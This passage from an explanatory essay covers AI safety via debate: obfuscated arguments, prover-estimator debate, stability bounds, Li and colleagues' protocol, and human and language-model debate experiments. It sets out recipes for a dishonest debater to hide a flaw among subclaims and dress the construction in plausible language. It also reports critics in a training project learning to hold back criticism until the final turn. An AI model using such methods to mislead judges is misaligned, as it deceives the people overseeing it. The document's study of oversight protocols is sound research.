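The challenge also requires Honest to create questions along with their answers, and for some problems this is as hard as solving them. In the essay's counterexample, the question gives an input x and asks for a second input w such that hashing the two together produces a fixed value, such as all zeros. To create such a question with a known answer, Honest would have to find a pair x and w that works, and with a good hash function even one such pair is extremely hard to find.

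The task becomes easy if the question may also specify the value to reach. Honest then chooses x and w first, calculates their hash and sets the result as the target. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell this target from a random one. Multiplying two primes is similar, because Honest chooses the answer first and derives the question from it.

More generally, Honest could pick a problem and a possible solution at random and see whether the solution passes the check. If it passes, Honest asks for a solution that passes, and if it fails, Honest asks for one that fails. Honest then always has an answer to its own question, but both kinds of question have to be common in the debates, or the copy could tell it was being tested.

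The essay rejects this requirement because reversing an easy question can make it very hard. For example, it is easy to find a route no longer than some limit between two points in a network, but finding a route longer than the limit that visits no point twice is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

The essay asks readers for a natural problem that splits into hard parts for which nobody can make trapdoor questions. The false claim that no two 257-bit inputs have the same SHA-256 output may come close, because Honest can't plant a matching pair in a function that is already fixed. Honest would have to ask about another function, and Dishonest's copy could tell the difference.

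### Whether the debaters would notice a flaw

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes described the difference between the two arguments in another way. She said that in some debates, like the one about the primality test, the splits match how the debaters understand the subject, and they could easily tell which part contained a flaw if there was one. In others, like the one about the range argument, they couldn't.

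Suppose a proof of a primality test applies the Miller–Rabin rule about square roots of 1 to every number instead of only to primes. A debater who knows why the rule holds for primes will quickly see, without going through the rest of the proof, that it fails for some other numbers, such as 15. No such knowledge helps a debater check the claim that N has no factor in some range of 309-digit numbers.

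Barnes treated size as a separate difference, and a debater can find a flaw in an argument even larger than Dishonest's. Suppose a judge understands doubling but not repeated squaring. To calculate the remainder when 2ᴺ⁻¹ is divided by N, where N is RSA-2048, the claimant would have to double about 10⁶¹⁶ times, which is too many steps for anyone to write out. But an opponent who knows about squaring can calculate the correct remainder after any number of doublings in about 2,000 squarings. The opponent can check the claimant's figure for the midpoint, name the half that contains the mistake, and repeat this on smaller and smaller sections, reaching a single false doubling after about 2,048 rounds. A computer can do all of this in less than a minute.

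Doubly-efficient debate would reject this argument as too long to write, although a competent opponent would find any mistake in it. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could accept such arguments and still reject the range argument, but the judge can't tell which kind it has been given. A judge who understood squaring wouldn't need the 10⁶¹⁶ doublings, and one who didn't would see only a single correct step of an enormous argument, as with the ranges. The two kinds were even harder to tell apart in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where nobody could point to a problem as well known as factoring. Barnes added that even a protocol that could distinguish them would miss anything a model has learned but can't support with an argument that people understand.

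## Can Honest win without finding the flaw?

Honest loses to the range argument because recursive debate requires the opponent to name a false subclaim. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debater who made the argument must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. Honest can win under these rules without knowing where the factor is, but some true arguments lose under them too.

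Here Alice makes the argument and Bob answers it. Either debater can be dishonest, but in the factoring example Alice is dishonest and Bob has the role of Honest.

### Giving odds instead of naming a subclaim

Applied to the question of whether N is prime, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether N is prime, and Bob states a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true.
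3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach a leaf, and the judge checks it. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses that amount if she was wrong.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose N is the product of two large primes and Alice claims it is prime. As in the earlier example, she splits the range into ten parts at each of three levels, so one of the 1,000 leaves is false. Bob knows from Fermat's test that N is composite, but not where the factor is, so he gives each of the ten subranges a 1/10 chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know either, and the subrange she picks probably doesn't contain the factor. If so, Bob's estimate for that subrange is off by only 1/10. When she splits it, he gives each part a 1/100 chance,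 and after the third split, a 1/1,000 chance. With q subclaims per split, his error is typically about 1/q at first and at most 1/q² after the next split.

At the leaf, Alice would naturally say that Bob is too pessimistic. In 999 debates out of 1,000 she is right and gains 0.001 points. In the other, the leaf contains the factor and she loses 0.999, so her average gain is exactly zero. Saying that Bob is too optimistic also averages zero. Under the older rules, she averaged 0.998 points per debate with the same argument.

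Bob's estimates also have to be consistent from one round to the next. After each split, a computer uses Bob's probabilities to draw a true-or-false answer for every subclaim, then checks whether those answers would make the claim that was split true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted. In the example, Bob gave a subrange a 10% chance of containing the factor and now gives each of its ten parts 1%. He may adjust each probability to the answers already drawn, so he can prevent any draw from putting the factor in two places. A factor then appears in 10% of the draws, matching his earlier estimate, so Alice gains nothing on average.

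This would fail if Alice knew the factor and Bob didn't, for instance because she had made N herself. She could pick the subrange with the factor every time and say that Bob was too confident it was empty. At the leaf, Bob would give a 99.9% probability that there was no factor, the judge would find one, and Alice would gain 0.999 even though her original answer was wrong. When a reader asked about such cases under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on the protocol, Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see her reasoning or the material she is working from.

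### When Bob attacks a true argument

Bob can use the same probabilities dishonestly. Suppose N is prime, Alice says so and proves it with the range argument, and Bob pretends N is composite. He again says the subranges have chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 of containing a factor. The judge finds no factor at the leaf, so Alice gains 0.001. Whether that is enough depends on what she would have earned if Bob had told the truth.

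Alice receives a small opening reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first estimate matches hers. Bob denies her this reward by pretending to disbelieve her. The stakes then rise by a fixed factor in every round, so that she can earn more by exposing his lie later. If the factor is 4 and the argument has three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the three consistency checks count for 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of Bob's error, and the leaf counts in full. With the range argument, Alice ends up with 1/1,000 instead of 1/256, so Bob gains by lying even though everything she said was true.

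Bob would not gain by lying if Alice's argument were more robust. Suppose each claim above the leaves rests on a majority of 99 subclaims, of which 66 are true. To make such a claim look false, Bob has to make at least 17 of the 66 look false, so on average his probabilities for them are wrong by 17/66, or about 26%. At each split, Alice picks the subclaim where his error is largest. That error is more than 1/4 after one split, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three, so she gains at least 1/64 at the leaf, over four times the reward he denied her. If Bob stops lying partway down, his new estimates contradict his old ones, and he is penalized at the consistency check.

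Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "stability" for the property that protects Alice. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A split is ρ-stable if answers drawn from these probabilities lead to the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means Bob can't be very wrong about the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about at least one subclaim.

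| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Subclaims Alice says are true | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 must be true | 10 | 10 |
| A majority of 99 must be true | 50 | 50 |
| A majority of 99 must be true | 66 | 3.9 |
| A majority of 3 must be true | 3 | 1.5 |
| At least 1 of 10 must be true | 1 | 1 |

For a two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4 when there are many subclaims. At least a sixth of all the subclaims must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which is a quarter of the two thirds that Alice says are true. For 99 subclaims, ρ is exactly 66/17.

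A conjunction, in which all q subclaims must be true, has ρ = q. Bob can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false and arrange the draws so that exactly one is false every time. Each probability is then off by at most 1/q, but the conclusion is always false. No split into q subclaims can have a higher ρ, so the range argument is as unstable as its width allows. Somebody who knows a factor can instead argue that N is composite because one particular subrange contains that factor. This argument is the last row of the table, and no argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims can be more stable.

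The definition originally measured Bob's error on each subclaim separately for every possible set of earlier answers, so it did not count coordinated errors as small. Suppose Bob makes exactly 17 randomly chosen papers out of 66 look false. His overall probability for each paper is off by only 26%, but if 16 of the first 65 papers have come out false, he has to say that the last one is certainly false. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim, so such errors now count as small.

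### What Bob's probabilities cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for an argument with d levels of splitting:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and every split is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the proportion of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes, at a cost to Bob.

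Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't gain by making her false arguments less stable. If she knows stable arguments for nearly all the questions, her best strategy is to answer nearly all of them correctly. Developers could also tell from her average reward whether training had worked, because she can't reach the average that completeness guarantees if she often answers incorrectly.

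Both guarantees are about averages over many questions. Soundness also assumes that Bob adapts to Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with one-billion-parameter models on reading-comprehension questions, but training did not reach the honest outcome that the theory predicts.

In the factoring example, Bob can work out suitable probabilities himself. For arguments in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct them. The procedure starts by treating all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test that uses Alice's abilities can tell Bob's answers from the true ones, the procedure shifts his probabilities to remove the difference. It stops when no such test gives more than a tiny advantage. Bob's probabilities may still be wrong,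 but Alice can't predict in which direction.

Nobody could run this procedure, since each correction uses the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The size of his calculation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) comes from listing every combination of answers, and each additional subclaim multiplies it by eight. It is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Bob could not handle the vote of 99 papers this way. A vote of three has the same protective effect and reduces the factor to 512.

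The margin η adds to Bob's calculation because it has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or Alice could earn as much from wrong answers as from right ones. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, η must be well below 1/256, and halving η makes Bob's calculation four times as large.

### Rejecting an argument for its shape

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob works out ρ for the split and doesn't estimate any probabilities. If ρ is above the developers' limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with some more likely than others, and the debate continues there. At the leaf, the judge compares Alice's answer with the truth.

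To find ρ, Bob looks at which combinations of errors would overturn Alice's conclusion. In complexity theory, a set of answers is a sensitive block if changing all of them reverses the result. Bob uses a linear program to give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ.

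A second method, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes as packing, gives the same number. It assigns weights to the sensitive blocks instead of the subclaims, and makes the total weight as large as possible while keeping the combined weight of the blocks containing any given subclaim to at most 1. In the argument about 1357, each of the seven subclaims is a sensitive block by itself. The first method must therefore give each subclaim a weight of 1, and the second can give each of these seven blocks a weight of 1, so both give ρ = 7.

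Bob can also use the weights to decide which subclaim to check. Suppose Alice says that a bridge is safe because the design calculation is correct and at least two of three load tests went well, and she says that all three did. A mistake in the calculation would overturn her conclusion, and so would mistakes about any two tests. The best weights are 1 for the calculation and 1/2 for each test, which makes ρ 2.5, so Bob picks the calculation 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the bridge is unsafe, Alice must have lied about the calculation or about at least two tests, and either way Bob picks a false subclaim at least 40% of the time. If he picked all four equally often, he would catch a lie about the calculation only 25% of the time.

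The general proof follows the same steps. If Alice's conclusion is false and her answers seem to support it, correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion. Her false answers are therefore a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1/64, as in the earlier example of majority votes, and 191 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability.

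This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice, which Li and colleagues expect will make training more stable.

If the limit on ρ is 4 and Alice presents the range argument in ten parts, Bob rejects it after the first split. He doesn't have to run Fermat's test, and the judge doesn't check anything.

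Alice could try to get under the limit by splitting the range into four parts at a time, so that each split has ρ = 4 and Bob can't object. For RSA-2048, however, she would need about 501 levels to reach leaves of a million numbers, and the protocol fixes the number of levels in advance. If the developers allow ten levels, four-way splits produce only about a million such leaves, enough for N of up to about 24 digits. If they allowed 501, Bob would have to pick at random at every level, as in the descent by guesswork, and his chance of catching the lie would again be about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰¹. The limit on ρ protects the judge only if the developers also keep ρᵈ small enough that they can run that many debates.

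### Losing the true arguments as well

Bob's test for instability uses only the form of Alice's argument and her answers. Suppose N is 1361, which is prime. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 36 into seven subranges and correctly says that none contains a factor. With a limit of 4, Bob rejects her argument just as he would reject the false one about 1357. The judge is never deceived, but Alice loses even though every statement in her argument was true.

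She can avoid this by choosing a better argument. If an odd number is composite, at least three quarters of the bases in the Miller–Rabin test are witnesses to that. Alice can therefore argue that N is prime because more than a quarter of the bases are not witnesses. If N is prime, she can truthfully say of every base that it is not a witness, and the conclusion could be false only if she were wrong about at least three quarters of them. This gives ρ = 4/3. She couldn't list all the bases, but she doesn't have to, because they all have the same weight and Bob can pick one at random and check it, which is one round of the Miller–Rabin test.

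Primality therefore has both a stable argument and an unstable one, so the ban does no harm here. It hurts a debater who knows that something is true but has only an unstable argument for it. Honest's compositeness proof is itself a conjunction, since every squaring must be right. If Alice splits 2,000 squarings in half repeatedly, ρ is 2 at each of 11 levels, which is under the limit. But Bob picks halves at random, so a debate catches a single wrong squaring only about once in 2,000 times. An opponent who repeated the calculation would find the mistake in the first debate. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't use this ability, because Bob doesn't have to know which of Alice's answers are correct.

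Beth Barnes raised the same objection to the 2025 protocol. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol did not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano wanted a judge to be able to tell an honest argument in which every step must hold from an obfuscated one of the same form. If a protocol rejects both, the judge isn't fooled but still can't tell them apart. Barnes also thought the title's claim to avoid obfuscation was "a bit misleading", and the July 2026 revision keeps the same title.

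Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute questioned whether Barnes was giving the result enough credit. He argued that people who had feared obfuscated arguments could make false answers win should change their minds considerably if such arguments can now only prevent true answers from winning. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as true answers failing to win, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. They agree on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved, but differ over how much it helps to rule out false answers if many true ones are lost too.

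That depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes's main comment, and the post says the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Buhl and colleagues, who built their safety case around the protocol, describe it as returning no answer when an argument is unstable. The protocol would then still be safe, but not very useful if this happened with a large fraction of the questions that matter. Barnes mentioned a likely case of correct answers without stable arguments, which she credited to Paul Christiano. A system that has learned to translate between languages without ever seeing translated texts may translate well because of countless small regularities, without having a short, robust argument for any particular translation.

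### Where stable arguments might come from

Independent evidence is one source of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the claims at the bottom of an argument have enough independent support, Alice can rebuild the argument with majority votes to make it stable. John von Neumann used a similar method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In a code review, for example, Alice could supply many tests. Bob might doubt each one, but the tests together could still show that the program works.

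The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. Three tests that rely on the same faulty measurement can all pass because of that fault. If the developers use majority votes to make arguments stable, both safety and usefulness depend on independence, and the developers have to establish it some other way. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent.

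In principle, Alice could always make an argument robust by changing the questions. Algebraic methods related to the codes that protect data from transmission errors can restate a problem so that a single false statement forces errors almost everywhere else. Irving explains in the discussion that this doesn't help, because the theorem also requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims, and in general she could not answer the restated questions.

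Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a separate approach for mathematics, in which debaters would have to support every mathematical subclaim with a computer-checked proof in Lean and would use prover-estimator debate only for claims that involve uncertain evidence. This would settle the factoring example, because Honest could submit the Fermat calculation with a proof of Fermat's theorem, and nobody could submit a valid proof that a composite number is prime. Honest could also prove true conjunctions in mathematics this way, provided the complete proof is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that all the relevant problems either are this precise or can be supported by many independent observations. A long legal or engineering argument may fit neither category, because it can have hundreds of steps that must all hold and that only a person can judge.

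### Why no set of rules can do better with unknown leaves

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible if asking the judge is the only way to learn whether a leaf is true. If every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, m checks can give an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. Their limit of m/qᵈ for a conjunction is a special case. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, needs at least 58 checks, which is not far below the protocol's 191 debates.

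Someone who wants to mislead a checker who can make m checks can choose a sensitive block at random so that each leaf is in it with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. The checks therefore hit the block with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If they all miss, changing the answers in the block reverses the conclusion without changing anything the checker has seen.

The same difficulty arises with one AI system instead of two. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols in which a single system convinces a weak judge who can consult a black box, such as a person's opinions. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the black box gives random answers and the result depends on all of them, the judge has to check every one.

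Chen and colleagues found two ways around this. The first works when the result stays the same unless more than a fraction ε of the answers change. A number of checks proportional to 1/ε is then enough, apart from minor factors. The second works when the answers in the black box are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A system that gives one false value therefore has to give false values nearly everywhere, or its answers won't fit a low-degree polynomial. Under standard cryptographic assumptions about what a cheating system can compute, the judge in this second protocol consults the black box only once.

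The lower bound by Li and colleagues doesn't apply to factoring, so it doesn't show that finding the false subrange is hard. Its proof treats the leaves as a black box and relies on being able to change the answers at unchecked ones, but nobody can change whether 23 divides 1357. N determines the answers at all the leaves, so a debater can learn about them by calculating with N. For example, Fermat's test shows that one of the leaves is false without checking any of them.

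The September 2026 factoring record, RSA-260, illustrates the gap. Its larger factor has 130 digits, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). If the debaters know only the length of the primes, the range for the smaller one contains about 7 × 10¹²⁸ numbers, or 7 × 10¹²² leaves of a million numbers each. A checker who could learn about these leaves only by asking the judge would have to check about 90% of them to be right 95% of the time. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a number this size at 74 bits, which corresponds to about 2 × 10²² guesses at a secret key. Eric Lu could factor RSA-260 because the number field sieve uses the arithmetic of N instead of searching the range.

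Human judgement is closer to a black box, since nobody has a formula for what a person will say about a step in an argument. The strongest known single-system protocols would require reading a person's judgement like the code of a program, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They suggest that better rules might instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Bob would then have to learn something about a leaf without asking the judge, as he does when he repeats a calculation and sees which half of it is wrong.

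## Does the same pattern arise where no factoring is involved?

The factoring example works because it combines three features, none of which is special to factoring.

Fermat's test gives Honest a quick reason to reject the conclusion. Without such a reason, neither debater would know the answer, so no debate could reveal it. The conclusion also depends on every subclaim, so one false subclaim is enough to hide the error. The location of the flaw depends on the value of p, which neither debater knows.

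Counting can have all three features too. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who know the exact total for one large range, but can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate the totals for ranges in between. Suppose Dishonest reports a total that is 8 too high. At each split, Dishonest estimates both halves and shares the remaining difference between them, so the average excess falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If the estimates are good, Dishonest's figure is probably correct once the range is small enough to count.

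Brown-Cohen and Irving give the everyday example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and whoever wrote it probably can't either. This example fits the pattern less well, because if the function has many bugs, random tests should find some of them. It resembles factoring only if a single rare bug is enough to make the program unsafe.

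### A construction that needs only logic

At the end of their 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument for any false claim, F. Dishonest picks another statement, A, which the debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- **1:** A is true.
- **2:** If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Honest knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true, so Honest can't tell which claim to dispute.

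Dishonest can split both claims again, using two more statements, B and C, that the debaters can't settle:

- **1.1:** If B is true, then A is true.
- **1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- **2.1:** If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- **2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 imply claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 imply claim 2. Exactly one of the four is false:

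| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | 2.1 |
| true | true or false | false | 2.2 |
| false | true | true or false | 1.1 |
| false | false | true or false | 1.2 |

If A is true, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because their consequence is true. Claim 2 is false, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, claim 2.1 is false, because its condition is true and its consequence is false, and claim 2.2 is true, because its condition is false. By the same reasoning, if C is false, claim 2.1 is true and claim 2.2 is false.

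If A is false, claim 2 is true, and so are claims 2.1 and 2.2. Whether 1.1 or 1.2 is the false claim then depends on B in the same way. If the three statements are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being the false one.

Each further split uses a false claim X and an unsettled statement P to make two claims. The first, "if P, then X", is true exactly when P is false. The second, that X follows from the first, is true exactly when P is true. Identifying the false claim therefore requires settling P. Dishonest can use the same P for every split on a level, so ten unsettled statements are enough for ten levels and 1,024 leaves. Exactly one leaf is false, and the truth values of the ten statements determine which one, as the leading bits of p do in the range argument.

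This construction does not depend on factoring or any other problem from cryptography, so a faster factoring method would not help Honest. Dishonest only needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle.

The construction differs from the range argument at the leaf. A judge can check any single number by dividing N by it, but a leaf such as claim 1.1 depends on A and B, which the judge probably can't settle either. With ten levels, the judge can only work out that a given leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Even if the descent reached the false leaf, the judge would probably accept it.

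In its bare form, though, the argument should make a judge suspicious, because A and F can be unrelated. A might be about the weather and F about bridges. Dishonest could also defend the opposite of F in the same way, so the argument gives no reason to believe either.

### Hiding the construction in ordinary language

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, Dishonest deals with this by choosing statements that look relevant. Dishonest looks for a statement that is probably true if Dishonest's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The statement should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantive enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer. Dishonest then argues that the statement is true and that the answer follows from it, and repeats this for whichever part Honest disputes.

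Honest can go wrong in two ways. If the statement is true and Honest disputes it, Dishonest can defend a true statement. If the statement is false and Honest disputes the inference instead, Dishonest can use the statement as an assumption. After many rounds, Dishonest either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

The same trouble can arise without a dishonest debater. In iterated amplification, a related method, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, passing these to copies of itself and combining the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate this process, and repeat the procedure with the new model. In the discussion under the 2020 post, one of its authors explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.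 A person who sees only part of the tree of subquestions may be unable to tell a bad split with a wrong answer from a good split with a right one.

### What happened in the physics debates

The researchers first saw the problem in debates between people. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

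Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was sure that it would if friction was ignored, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As Dishonest, she used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would squirt further. As Honest, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

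Like Fermat's test, the perpetual motion argument gives a good reason to reject the conclusion but doesn't identify the faulty step. A judge might well have found it more convincing than the Bernoulli argument. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because they wanted judges to decide a debate by checking one small claim. They expected this check to work better than weighing two large arguments in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

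In the 2020 debates, the debaters were members of the research group, their helpers and paid contractors. Barnes told Filan that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, who came from an online marketplace for small tasks. Judges from a similar service, Positly, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the group began to screen them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one easy physics question. This selected careful people who would still find the debate questions hard.

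Barnes and Christiano published dishonest arguments for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They drew each argument as a tree of questions, with Honest's and Dishonest's answers beside each question. In one tree, two "yes" answers to subquestions are supposed to show that something speeds up. A flaw could be an obviously worse answer by Dishonest, or a place where the answers to the subquestions don't support the answer to the question above them.

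They found no easy way to locate the flaw in any of these trees except to look over every question. At every early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. They also thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

For comparison, they drew parts of two honest arguments. One had around 30 questions with less than half of it expanded, and the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. In the other, about icebergs, they thought Honest would probably lose if a particular question went to the judge. Honest would have to rebuild that part of the argument to account for all the forces on the iceberg.

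They considered two ways a judge might recognise the dishonest trees. The first is to check whether the argument matches the debater's actual reasons for believing the conclusion. But an honest expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, and then has to give the judge a different argument that spells everything out. The second is to look for trees that are long and need every part to hold, but honest trees can be like that too.

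### Whether other experts could have found the flaws

Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often an opponent found the flaw in one of these arguments, how often such an argument led a judge to choose the wrong answer, or how many attempts it took to build a good one. Their evidence is a few examples and their own assessment of them.

A reader asked whether the researchers had shown the transcripts to other experts. The reader pointed out that Honest's probabilities in the ball debate were the same as those of somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false and doubted every part equally. Another physicist might have known more. Barnes replied that they had not tested this systematically and would be excited if somebody did. She added that AI systems might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

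She was equally cautious with Filan in 2021. She said the group had produced several such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not firmly established the result in a way that should convince other people. She remained pessimistic. In mechanics, she might notice that an argument looked odd because one about energy would usually be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

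### How much would Honest have to know?

By 2025 Barnes had further doubts, and wrote in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the recipe might fail "given some relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge". She didn't say which assumptions, but the recipe's success clearly depends on how much Honest knows. Over ten two-way splits, Honest would reach the flaw in about one in 1,000 debates by guessing, about 3% of debates by picking the right part 70% of the time, and about 35% by picking it 90% of the time.

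Dishonest therefore needs a long series of relevant statements about which Honest has almost no idea. Factoring provides one, because each further bit of p is as hard to guess as the last. In physics, the facts are connected, so somebody who understands a problem well enough to reject the conclusion may also have a view on most of the statements used to support it. Barnes's trouble with the Bernoulli argument shows that this doesn't always help, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it fails.

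Barnes also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have argued poorly. They could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the debates overstate how often an honest expert has only a fragile argument to offer. But more stable arguments from Honest wouldn't make the flaws in Dishonest's arguments any easier to find.

Irving thought that later experiments had been too underpowered "in various ways" to detect the problem, so researchers had done too little detailed work on it. If experts pick the flawed half 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 separate choices for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from guessing. Three argument trees can't supply that many independent choices.

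Barnes preferred studies with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. Showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many examples, so researchers can put little effort into each one, and the resulting shallow debates are unlikely to reveal hidden flaws.

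### Experiments with language models

None of the experiments with language models described in this section measures how often obfuscated arguments occur or how often they succeed.

Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate came closest in intention, but they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power. In a sample debate after they trained a three-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim had no direct connection to the one above it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. A debater this unsure can't reproduce the factoring example, in which Honest is certain that the conclusion is false.

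*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether judges accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones in programming, logic and mathematics. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. When it disagreed, it often had something concrete to show the judge, such as a test case on which a program might fail. Judges did as well with only the solution and the critic's opening statement as they did with further rebuttals, so these debates didn't depend on following a dispute down through several levels.

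Their judges also relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. A judge like that might reject a flawed solution because the critic called it wrong, even if the critic couldn't find the flaw. Readers couldn't tell from the judge's verdicts alone whether the flaw was hidden.

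The same limitation applies to the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The gain in accuracy doesn't show what the critic could do if it detected that an argument was wrong but couldn't locate the faulty step.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, concerns a different weakness. In a training project presented by Lennie Wells and a colleague, critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn. The post recommends a rule from American competitive debating that bans new arguments in the closing speeches, but reports no test of it. Such a rule could stop a critic from holding back a flaw it has found, but it would not help an honest critic who has found none. The writer found Barnes's 2020 posts only after publishing, and suggested revisiting that work with today's models.

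Researchers have proposed more suitable tests. Jacob Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. This would test how often a true answer has a stable argument. To test for hidden flaws, Guan and Hou recommend using deep trees in which some parts are much harder to check than others, and measuring directly whether the debaters can expose the errors. They advise waiting until training is stable, which they had not achieved even in debates where nobody was trying to hide anything.
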